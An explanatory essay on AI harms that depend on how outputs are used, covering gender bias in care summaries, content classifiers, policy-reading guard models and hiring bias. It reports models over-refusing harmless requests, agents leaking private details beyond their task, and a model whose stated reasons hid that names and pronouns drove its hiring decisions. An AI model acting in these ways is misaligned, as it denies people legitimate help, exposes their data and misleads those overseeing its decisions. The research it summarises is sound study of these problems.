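# Harms that depend on how an AI output is used

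## How an unobjectionable text can lead to a harmful decision

Employers, lenders, insurers, care services and government offices use artificial intelligence to help them make decisions about people. A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of writing to generate text, may rank job applicants, summarise a loan file or condense the notes of a home visit. Its *output* is whatever it produces, whether a text, score, ranking, summary or action. The *decision* is what a person or organisation then does to someone based on that output, such as rejecting an application. *Harm through use* is harm that results from the decision and that nobody could identify from the output alone. For example, a ranked list of candidates can contain no offensive words and still lead an employer to reject a qualified person.

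Language model filters screen text, so it is unclear where to check for harm that depends on how the text is used. Some people would give the filter more context. Others would train the model to treat people fairly, have its supplier restrict what customers may use it for, or leave the text alone and examine who received what. A study of English care records shows why the question is hard.

### The care summaries

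English councils provide long-term care to older people according to need. The social worker who assesses someone describes their needs in a "pen portrait", which a language model can shorten. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether the shortened version changes when only the person's gender changes.

Rickman started from the records of 3,046 older adults in one London authority, dating from 2010 to 2020, and kept portraits of between 200 and 500 words. He dropped those that would make no sense with the pronouns changed, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy. Llama 3, a model from Meta, corrected the spelling and then rewrote each portrait for the opposite gender. Rickman counted the words in each sentence of both versions, ignoring words such as "man" and "woman", and removed any pair whose counts did not match. That left 617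 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The people described were 82.5 years old on average. Each pair is a *counterfactual pair*, meaning two versions of one case that differ only in a trait such as gender, race or neighbourhood.

Four models then summarised both versions of every portrait at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and two 2019 models that served as benchmarks, Meta's BART and Google's T5. Rickman compared the male and female summaries for sentiment (how positive a scoring program rates the wording), the number of terms on themes such as physical health, and the frequency of individual words. He dropped a third sentiment program because it rated the male and female originals differently even though their content was the same.

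Llama 3's summaries for women and men did not differ significantly on any measure. They used 13,696 physical-health terms for the women and 13,618 for the men. Gemma's summaries used 14,391 physical-health terms for the women and 15,065 for the men, and 3,351 mental-health terms for the women and 3,623 for the men. Gemma's choice of words differed more sharply. It used "unable" 276 times for women and 373 times for men, and "complex" 105 times for women and 167 times for men. Of its 19 uses of "disabled", 18 were about men. It also tended to open a woman's summary by describing the document, with a phrase such as "the text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", and a man's by describing the man.

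The difference is easier to see in the paired texts than in the counts. In one pair, an 84-year-old man living alone had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the same person described as a woman was "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. In another, the man went into hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had a fall and "subsequent health complications".

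Gemma mostly left illnesses out of the women's summaries rather than adding them to the men's. Rickman checked whether any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in its original. Across all four models, he found 18 cases in about 1.6 million opportunities for a model to invent a diagnosis. A social worker checking a woman's summary for false statements would therefore usually find none.

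The 2019 models' summaries also differed by gender, though less consistently. BART ended a woman's summary with the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" but left this out of the man's. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few uses for the difference to be statistically significant. Rickman points out that a single such sentence could still sway a professional who acts on it, so even a sound test over hundreds of documents can miss a difference that matters to one person.

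Councils allocate care by need, and the summary can shape what a busy care manager believes the need to be. Rickman studied only the texts, and nobody in the study assessed a client from a summary, so the effect on care decisions wasn't tested. He makes the reasonable guess that a face-to-face assessment would correct some of the first impression, but probably not all of it.

The age of the models also limits the finding. According to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*, Google responded that Gemma had already reached its third generation. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), the university's announcement of the study, more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but it is unclear which models. Llama 3's clean result does not show that the model is free of gender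 bias in general. Rickman cites other work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia, and in his own study Llama 3 had also prepared the texts. The study still provides quite solid evidence for a narrower finding, that two models of the same generation, given the same records, differed in a way that no reader of a single summary could have noticed.

### What a content classifier looks for

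A *content classifier* is a program that scores a prompt or an output for harmful content and blocks or flags it if the score is above a threshold. OpenAI offers developers a free one. According to its documentation, the developer's application submits the user's prompt, the model's answer, or both. For each of 13 categories, the classifier returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the content belongs in that category. The application then follows its own policy, which may be to show the text, withhold it, send it to a person for review, or act against the user's account. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for that policy and not as an automatic decision to block.

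A developer who wants an automatic block picks a threshold. The documentation gives the example of a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence, which an application with a threshold of 0.8 would block. The application blocks a text *x* if *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *s* is the score and *t* the threshold, so the decision depends on that text alone.

Rickman's test has a different form. He adopted a standard known as counterfactual fairness, under which a system treats a person fairly if its output would be just as likely had the person belonged to another group, everything else being equal. For the care summaries that means

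P(summary *y*, with gender set to female) = P(summary *y*, with gender set to male), for every *y*.

This condition compares two probabilities, so a single text cannot satisfy or violate it. The differences are also small. Gemma's summaries were on average more positive for women by 0.007 on one of Rickman's sentiment measures and by 0.042 on the other, both on scales from 0 to 1. These gaps appear in averages over thousands of summaries. Summaries of two different people will vary by far more than that for ordinary reasons, so no threshold on an individual text could detect the gaps.

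OpenAI's 13 moderation categories cover harassment, hate, advice on illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with subdivisions for content such as threats, material involving minors and graphic detail. "Hate" means content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" on grounds such as race, gender or disability. A summary that calls a frail woman independent does not meet this definition. Rickman did not run his summaries through a moderation filter, but it is hard to see which category the Gemma examples could have triggered.

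Greater accuracy would not change this. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports classifier scores of 0.950 for sexual content, 0.790 for hate and 0.637 for threatening harassment, on a measure where 1 is perfect. A classifier that scored 1 in every category would still pass the care summaries, because none of the categories concerns unequal treatment. The document also addresses fairness, explaining that classifiers of this kind can learn to classify a sentence as hateful merely because it names a particular group, and that OpenAI added synthetic training examples to reduce the effect. This makes the filter's scores fairer but does not affect whether the texts passing through it treat people alike.

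The document also states that the classifier's main purpose is to help developers protect their users and applications. In a care service, the user is the social worker, but the person who could be harmed is the client, who may never see the software. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction between the reader of an output and its subject, and notes that a subject can be harmed without interacting with the system.

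The classifier does a different job, so none of this is a defect in it. Filters can also use more than a fixed list of categories. For example, a guard model, which is a language model used as a content classifier, can often take a written policy as input.

### Harm in the portrayal and harm in the allocation

Fairness researchers distinguish *allocational harm*, the unfair loss of a resource or opportunity such as a job, a loan or care, from *representational harm*, the demeaning or stereotyped portrayal of a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) credits the distinction to Barocas and colleagues (2017) and cites an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women as an example of representational harm. A classifier can find a slur or a crude stereotype in a text, but it cannot find the harm of a refused loan there, because that harm occurs outside the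 text, even if a letter announces the refusal.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how skewed portrayals in training data can lead a model to encode assumptions about who is employable or creditworthy. Those assumptions then carry over into decisions once an organisation builds the model into its procedures. The paper also describes a related category, quality-of-service harm, in which a system works worse for some groups of users. If a model misreads a dialect, for example, speakers who depend on it at work can end up with lower pay.

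Gemma's summaries fit awkwardly into this scheme. Rickman classes the differences between the male and female versions as allocational because they may influence who receives services, but he measured a difference in portrayal and inferred the effect on allocation. No sentence in the summaries demeans women, so a reader who saw only the female version would not notice the difference. It became visible only when Rickman generated the male version and compared the two.

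Measurement of harm has focused on what is easy to observe. Rauh and colleagues reviewed the benchmarks then used to test language models for harmful text and found none that directly measured unequal allocation of resources or opportunities. The benchmarks assessed portrayals, or whether a model performed a task equally well for different groups. The link between these results and real-world loss remained an assumption.

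### Three ways for harm to escape a single text

Rauh and colleagues distinguish *instance harm*, which a single output causes by itself, from *distributional harm*, which appears only over many outputs. A slur is an instance harm. The sentence "he was a doctor" harms nobody by itself, but a model may make doctors male far more often than not when the prompt leaves the gender open, and that skew is visible only when its outputs are counted. The care summaries are another example of distributional harm. To find such harm, an organisation has to create or collect other cases for comparison, which a filter that checks one text at a time doesn't have.

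Other harm comes from relying on the text. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), from Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, covers a pilot in which a language model summarised the transcripts of asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Home Office specialists checked every summary before it went into the pilot. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page. A summary that omits an arrest or a threat reads as smoothly as one that includes it. A summary with such an omission does no harm if nobody uses it, but the same summary does grave harm if an official refuses protection because the claimant seems never to have mentioned the arrest.

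The government and its critics describe this tool differently, and both descriptions are accurate. In an April 2026 answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris said that the tool is an aid to case working and that officials cannot use it to decide a claim. A legal opinion reported on by the immigration-law service EIN stresses that the tool creates new text for the decision-maker to consider, whereas an index would only organise the source. A person therefore decides the claim after reading the model's account of what the claimant said.

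The third route to harm is the combined effect of many decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines employers that screen applicants with models from the same vendor, pymetrics. Where two companies use the same model, a rejection at one entails a rejection at the other. Each employer sees an applicant who fell short on a test, but the applicant is rejected repeatedly for a single reason. Group disparities can also go unnoticed in individual decisions, since it is hard to tell from one rejection how an employer treats women or older workers. Auditors therefore compare the share of each group that passes, for instance with the impact ratio.

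These routes can combine. Gemma's summaries can hurt someone only if the two versions differ and a care manager relies on the one in the file. If many councils bought the same product, a small bias could add up to a national pattern that no council had the figures to detect.

### From model to outcome

Reviews of the harms of language models now commonly separate what a system generates from what happens when people use it. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) lists "direct output" harms separately from "downstream application" harms, and includes high-stakes decisions in the latter. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division and places clinical errors and biased decisions downstream, where an output displaces professional judgement. Somebody could check the output at several points between its generation and the downstream harm.

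| Point | What happens there | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Generates the output | The provider, which trained it |
| Provider's service | Carries prompts and outputs between customer and model, often with filters and rules on use | The provider |
| Deployer's application | Supplies the instructions and the records, and puts the output in front of staff or into another program | The deployer, or a vendor that sold it the product |
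| Human reviewer | Checks the output before it takes effect | A member of the deployer's staff |
| Decision | Rejects, approves or allocates | The deployer |
| Outcome | A person gets the job, loan or care, or goes without | The person affected lives with it |

The *provider* is the company that supplies the AI model, such as Google for Gemma. A *vendor* builds a product for a particular task, such as screening job applications, and sells it to *deployers*. These are the organisations, such as employers, banks and councils, that use a model or product to help make decisions. One company can fill more than one of these roles, and one of them may play no part when the model is used. Rickman ran his four models in a secure research environment, with no provider's service, and so no provider's filter, between the models and the user. The same would be true for social workers at a council that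 downloaded Gemma and ran it on its own machines.

Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that no single actor in such a chain has a complete view of the system's behaviour or its risks. For example, the provider may not know that a prompt concerns a care assessment, and the council cannot inspect the training data. Providers also update models after release, and deployers change their instructions and source documents, so the system an inspector examined may not be the one running a week later.

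Organisations rely most readily on human reviewers, but the care case suggests some caution. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) reports on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute with staff at 17 local authorities who use AI to transcribe and summarise their conversations with clients. One such tool was in use in 85 authorities in 2025. Some social workers spent a few minutes checking the output and others spent hours. They had caught serious mistakes, including false reports that a client had suicidal thoughts. Parker suggests that a slight but persistent gender bias might be harder for them to spot than a plain error. That seems right, because a social worker who was at the meeting can recognise a false statement, but she has no summary of an otherwise identical client of another gender to compare with the one she is checking.

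## The view that a filter can judge use if it is told the context

A content classifier would pass the care summaries partly because it has no information about who wants the text or what they will do with it. Supporters of context-aware moderation think this can be fixed. They hold that a text is acceptable or unacceptable only in relation to a set of rules and a situation, so a filter that receives the text, the rules and the situation can judge uses that a fixed classifier can't.

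Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), engineers at the games platform Roblox, point out in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* that material about dating may suit a product for adults but not one for under-18s. A filter with a single fixed standard will be wrong for one of the two products, however accurately it applies that standard.

In hiring, an analyst needs a list of applicants' ages to check whether a company turns away older people, and a recruiter could use the same list to turn them away. A filter given only the list has to treat both requests alike, so supporters of this view propose giving it the context as well.

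### What the filter receives

Instead of comparing one text's score with a threshold, a context-aware filter computes a verdict

*v* = *g*(*p*, *x*, *R*, *c*),

where *p* is the prompt, *x* the output, *R* the deployer's written rules and *c* a description of the situation. The verdict can be a plain yes or no, or a list of the rules that the exchange breaks.

Many answers mean little without the prompt. "Candidates 4, 9 and 12" is harmless if a recruiter asked who could start in March, but discriminatory if the recruiter asked which applicants were likely to become pregnant. Some evidence suggests that filters benefit from seeing more of the exchange. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters and compared their results on whole conversations with those on single statements or requests. It set aside five that performed too poorly to compare. Of the other 14, 12 did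 better on conversations about computer code and 13 on conversations about cybersecurity. A conversation also has more places where a violation can appear, so better use of context may explain only part of the gain.

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a policy-reading guard model compares each exchange with a written policy. The deployer writes the policy in everyday language, and its application sends it to the guard with every exchange. The guard returns a verdict, and the application acts on it. Nandwana and colleagues labelled training data for their own guard in a similar way. They gave the labelling model a single prompt containing Roblox's community standards, the chatbot's standing instructions, the user's message and the chatbot's answer. The deployer can edit its policy without retraining the guard, and if the guard identifies the rule that an output broke, staff can check whether it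 was right.

The context includes who is asking, for whom and for what purpose. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) had evaluators rate the safety of advice on money and health. Evaluators who knew the user's circumstances gave the same advice lower safety scores than evaluators who knew nothing about the user. For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from 5 out of 7 to 3 with that information.

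### Contextual integrity

Many researchers who want to describe a situation precisely borrow a theory of privacy called *contextual integrity*, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004 and developed in a 2009 book. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Five things describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

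Suppose a job applicant tells the interview coordinator that she has epilepsy, solely so that the company can arrange a suitable room. If the coordinator forwards her message to the manager who ranks the candidates, the words stay the same but the sender, recipient and purpose change. A filter that only looks for sensitive words would have to block both messages or neither. A filter that is also given the recipient and the terms on which she shared the information could allow the first message and block the second.

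The theory gives a filter a place to record the facts that the text alone leaves out, but it covers only part of harm through use. A lender may properly receive an applicant's income, address and payment history, on terms the applicant accepted, and still refuse the loan unfairly. Every flow of information in that case is appropriate, but the lender uses the information wrongly.

### CASE-Bench

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses contextual integrity to test whether context changes people's judgements of safety, and whether language models' judgements change with them. It takes 450 requests that look harmful from an existing collection, SORRY-Bench. Each request appears once with a context meant to make it safe to answer and once with a context meant to make it unsafe, giving 900 items. The project's code repository, under the account name BriansIDP, stores each context as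 a set of contextual-integrity parameters, along with the individual votes and the share of people who chose "safe".

About 21 crowd workers judged each item. Earlier benchmarks had mostly relied on a majority vote among a few annotators, so Sun and colleagues used a power analysis to calculate how many people they needed to detect a difference reliably. Context substantially affected the judgements, and the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was below 0.0001.

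Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page lists how often seven language models agreed with the human majority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at 89%, Llama 3 70B reached 86%, and GPT-4o came last at 78%, behind the smaller GPT-4o mini at 81%. If the majority changed its verdict between the two contexts of every request, a model that ignored context would agree with it half the time. The majority did not always change its verdict, since the benchmark counts requests about crimes against children as unsafe in any context, but scores this high still suggest the models used the context. Their mistakes were often too strict. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches in the safe contexts, particularly for commercial models.

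All seven models date from 2024 or earlier. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, most of them newer, on 398 harmless purposes behind harmful-looking requests, derived from CASE-Bench. In one example, a user taking a marketing course asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media. For each purpose, the researchers listed the information the user legitimately needed, about 18 items on average. The models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the items when given only the request, and between 25.1% and 72.1% when the request stated the purpose. GPT-5.4 went from 31.4% to 63.2%, while its average harmfulness on a five-point scale rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. The models had the information but withheld it because they misread the request.

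These experiments are good evidence that context improves judgements about whether to answer a request. They don't involve an employer or lender acting on the answer, and they assume the stated context is true.

### Whether guard models can follow a written policy

A deployer's policy helps only if the guard applies it correctly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including discrimination, privacy and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty. At the lowest level, the guard can check each rule separately. The middle level adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one. At the top level, the researchers rewrote the policy around invented concepts so that a model couldn't rely on what it had learned about safety in training.

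The guard has to list every rule the conversation breaks. The table shows how often a model's list was exactly right. "Whole policy" means the model read all the rules at once, and "one rule at a time" means it judged each rule separately, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered for it.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
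| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B, one rule at a time | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

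GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are general-purpose models, and the other three are guard models. The ten general-purpose models in the study scored 39.2% to 58.1% at the lowest level, 19.3% to 35.3% at the middle level, and 3.5% to 13.7% at the top level. Of the two remaining guard models, a smaller GPT-OSS-Safeguard did somewhat worse than the large one, and ShieldLM scored close to zero at every level.

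An exact match is a demanding standard, because the average conversation breaks about six rules and one mistake counts as failure. A filter that only has to block an output needs to find just one broken rule. Zhang and colleagues also measured wrong and missing rules as a share of all the rules that either the model or the answer key listed. For GPT-5.5, that share was 10.3% at the lowest level, 15.3% at the middle level and 30.8% at the top. The middle level is probably the best guide to hiring, because a real hiring policy has many exceptions but few invented concepts.

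The kinds of error matter as much as their number. At the lowest level, models often matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker was denying it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a chatbot's report of a prohibited view as an endorsement. When a rule had exceptions, models tended to rely on one phrase that seemed to trigger the exception and miss other details that ruled it out. A recruitment guard that made these errors might block an applicant's account of fighting age discrimination, or excuse a recruiter because they mentioned an equality review.

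Some of this looks fixable. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from a low setting to the highest improved its score by 5.5 points at the middle level and 14.5 at the top level, on a measure that gives credit for near matches. GPT-OSS-Safeguard improved greatly when it judged one rule at a time, so much of its difficulty was in combining the policy's rules.

Training helps too, at least with images. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, paired each of 265 images with several policies, nearly always including at least one that permits the image and one that blocks it. Their main score credits a model only when it changes its verdict correctly as the policy changes. Llama Guard 4, a specialised guard from Meta, scored 1.6 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 scored 45.5. The researchers then trained a small model on matched pairs, with a penalty

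*L* = max(0, *m* − [*s*(*q*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻)]),

where *q*⁺ is an image with a policy that blocks it, *q*⁻ is the same image with a policy that permits it, *s* is the model's score for "unsafe", and *m* is the gap that the researchers want between the two scores. The penalty disappears only when the blocking policy produces a score at least *m* higher than the permitting one. Because the image is the same, the model can achieve this only by using the policy. It scored 72.1 overall and 70.4 on policies that it had not seen in training. Nobody has shown the same gain for recruitment texts, but the method doesn't depend on anything peculiar to images.

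### Agents that can see the context and still share too much

A model may have all the relevant facts but fail to apply the norm. Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested this in *Capable but Careless* with AgentCIBench, a set of 117 scenarios for computer-use agents, which are language models that operate a person's email, calendar and other applications. In each scenario, the agent has to send or post something for a particular recipient, and only some of the items in the user's applications belong in the message. For example, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent includes personal shopping from the same list.

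Twelve of the 15 agents disclosed something they should have withheld in more than half of the scenarios, and the average rate was 67.9%. Agents that did the task well did not necessarily leak less. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything the recipient needed in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 included everything needed in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. Goel and Gurevych treat the figures as a way to rank agents. The rates do not estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that had already led other models to disclose too much. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues simulated work inside companies and found violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%.

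These results are evidence against the idea that a model will work out the norms of a setting from the facts alone. They are weaker evidence against using a separate filter with explicit rules. Goel and Gurevych tried three simple remedies, and each cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points among the runs in which the agent attempted the task. The agents also did the task better. A filter that knows the recipient could check a message before it is sent, but it would need the skill that most of these agents lacked.

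### What the hiring and finance tests measure

POLY-GUARD has sections on human resources and finance, but both test texts rather than the uses at issue here. For human resources, Kang and colleagues extracted rules from company policies and had language models write emails, chat messages and feedback forms that break those rules. They then had a model change each text slightly to make it acceptable. The section covers discriminatory hiring only as something that a person writes in a message, and doesn't include decisions to accept or reject applicants.

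The finance section is about people who want help with wrongdoing, such as insider trading, money laundering or false audit records. Kang and colleagues used a model to extract the rules and told it to skip ordinary compliance and professional practice. The tests cover requests and conversations that break the remaining rules, and none examines which borrowers receive loans.

The filters differ widely on these texts. The F1 measure combines the share of violations a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. IBM's Granite Guardian models reached an F1 of 84.6 out of 100 on one part of the human resources section and 90.4 on finance, while OpenAI's moderation service scored 9.6 and 16.6 on the same parts. A bank that wants to stop staff from using a chatbot for fraud has good reason to prefer Granite Guardian, but it can't infer from the finance score that the bank's loan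 summaries treat applicants fairly.

### A policy for a résumé assistant

An invented example shows where a policy-reading guard helps and where it doesn't. Suppose an employer gives recruiters an assistant that reads applications, and writes this policy for the guard:

1. The assistant may summarise an application and compare it with the written requirements of the job.
2. Nobody may use the assistant to rank or exclude applicants by age, sex, race, religion, disability or pregnancy, or by a detail that stands in for one of these, such as graduation year.
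3. As an exception to rule 2, the equality team may request such details to check past decisions for bias.
4. Health information that an applicant gave to arrange an interview may go only to the interview coordinator.

A recruiter asks for the 12 strongest applicants for a sales job and tells the assistant to leave out anyone who graduated before 2000, because the team is young. The assistant lists 12 names, and the employer's application sends them to the guard with the request, the policy and a note that the account belongs to a recruiter. The guard classifies graduation year as a stand-in for age and blocks the list under rule 2, because the exception does not cover recruiters. A classifier given only the 12 names would have had nothing to flag. If the equality team asked for the graduation years of last year's rejected applicants, the guard would allow the answer.

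Another recruiter asks for a 60-word summary of each of 400 applications, one at a time, and invites the people whose summaries look strongest. Half the applicants are men and half are women, and the two groups are equally qualified. The model mentions management experience a little less often for the women, much as Gemma mentioned illnesses less often for women in the care records. Every summary is accurate, and rule 1 permits it. The guard passes all 400, and the recruiter invites 60 men and 42 women, or 30% of the men and 21% of the women. Dividing the women's selection rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.7.

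If the employer changed its policy to require every summary to mention all management experience, a guard that also received the original application could catch each omission. But someone would have to know in advance which omission mattered, and in the care study this emerged only after Rickman had compared thousands of summaries. A general rule to treat men and women equally would not help, because the guard would still check one application at a time. The employer could also supply a second version of each application with the gender changed, or a running count of invitations by gender, but the guard would then be running a counterfactual test or an audit rather than filtering a text.

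### If the context is missing or false

Critics object that the context given to such a filter may be incomplete or untrue. Defenders can answer that a filter can request missing information. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi, Suciu and colleagues identify ambiguity as a crucial barrier to good judgements about what to disclose, and show that a model's written reasons for its decision can reveal what is ambiguous. A filter could use those reasons to determine what to request, and apply the stricter rule until it receives an answer.

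Asking seems to work when the user is honest. When users explained their purpose after the first reply, the models that Zheng and colleagues tested supplied between 37.0% and 75.2% of what the users legitimately needed, compared with 15.3% to 49.6% when users merely objected, rephrased the request or made small talk. The explanations also led to more harmful answers. The worst answer in each conversation was on average more harmful than the first, by 0.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.4 for Qwen3-Next-80B on the five-point scale. Every purpose in that experiment was harmless by design, so the results do not show what happens when a user lies.

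Users may describe their purpose falsely, but defenders of this view can point out that an employer's own systems can supply the account holder's role, the vacancy and where the output will go. A signed statement of purpose also gives the provider a record it can use to enforce its usage rules. For the gravest harms, a filter can ignore the stated purpose, as CASE-Bench does for crimes against children.

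The view is fairly strong for a workplace tool but weaker for a public chatbot, where the user's account of themselves may be the only context available. Even in a workplace, an honest description can be wrong. A council may tell the filter that its care summaries are background reading for a manager who will also see the full assessment. If the manager is busy and allocates hours of care from the summary alone, the role, the recipient and the stated purpose are all still correct, but the filter has no information about how much weight she gave the text.

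## The view that the model itself should be made to judge people fairly

A context-aware filter depends on the information each deployer gives it. Supporters of repair at the source would rather change the model so that it gives the same answer about two people with the same record, regardless of who is asking or what the policy is.

The main argument for this view is that a correction the provider makes in training reaches everyone who uses the model. Thousands of employers may use one model, and few of them will ever test it for bias. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models for hiring without adapting them, and cite anecdotal evidence that some recruiters do so without their employer's approval. A correction made in training also remains when a deployer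 downloads the model and runs it without the provider's filters.

### Anthropic's 2023 test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early study of the problem, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 70 scenarios that call for a decision about a person, such as whether to offer a job or approve credit. They varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 yes-or-no questions, which they put to Claude 2.0. The model favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured older people.

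They scored discrimination by comparing the log-odds of a favourable answer for one group with those for a baseline group:

score = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)],

where *p* is the probability of a "yes" for the group and *p*₀ the probability for the baseline. Equal treatment gives a score of 0. Adding a few sentences to the prompt, such as a warning that discrimination would have legal consequences, cut the score to about 0.15. If a baseline applicant has a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of 0.15 gives the other applicant about 54%. The new decisions had a correlation of about 92% with the original ones, so the model had not simply started to answer at random. On this evidence, a deployer could remove most of the bias with a short instruction.

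### When the prompt resembles a real vacancy

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt contains the details of a real employer. They took 111 real résumés from information technology and changed only the names and pronouns. The model decided whether to interview each candidate, and every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, one of them from Anthropic's study. Without the employer details, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates stayed below 2 percentage points for all four open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download.

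Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11, although the anti-bias instructions were the same. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page was causing the gaps, but they were about as large after it was deleted.

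The models' stated reasons did not reveal that names and pronouns affected their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one pair, it gave two explanations that each sound reasonable alone. It recommended interviewing Tamika Williams, judging her largely military experience to be transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, counting his military background as a possible poor fit with a technology company.

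Instructions have done poorly in other tests too. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested asking the model to explain its reasoning and adding a statement in favour of diversity, and neither worked consistently. A fairness instruction failed with Japanese résumés in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), and Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, found anti-bias prompts unreliable for mortgage applications. Supporters of fixing the model itself cite these results, arguing that if an instruction works only until someone pastes in a company description, deployers can't be expected to find the right wording themselves.

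### Editing the model while it runs

Karvonen and Marks's own remedy changes the model's internal calculations. As a model reads a text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a *direction*, a particular pattern of change across those numbers. The remedy finds the directions for race and gender and moves every applicant to the same neutral point along them, in four steps:

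1. Run the model on two sets of texts that differ in the trait, for example in whether the names are typically White or typically Black. At each layer, average the activations for each set. Call the averages *r*₊ and *r*₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number in the result by its usual spread, *σ*, so that numbers that vary a lot anyway don't dominate. Scale the result to length 1. This is the direction *u*, which is proportional to (*r*₊ − *r*₋)/*σ*.
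3. Find the midpoint between the groups, *b* = ½(⟨*r*₊, *u*⟩ + ⟨*r*₋, *u*⟩), where ⟨*r*, *u*⟩ is how far *r* lies along *u*.
4. When the model reads a real application, replace each activation *v* with *v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*.

Because *u* has length 1, the new activation's component along *u* is ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) = *b*, whatever *v* was. If the two groups' averages are 3 and 1, every applicant's value becomes 2, and the rest of the activation doesn't change. The edit applies to every word at every layer and needs no retraining. Setting the value to zero would be simpler, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

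The edit reduced the gaps in the four open-weight models to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. Karvonen and Marks had computed the directions from Anthropic's invented scenarios, but the edit still worked on real résumés. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni network at a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown, which is a clue to race that deleting names would not remove.

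The side effects varied by model. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. With the realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate also rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't easily explain a shift this large. Closing an 11-point gap by raising the lower group would lift the average by only 5.5 points, so the edit probably made this model more lenient in general.

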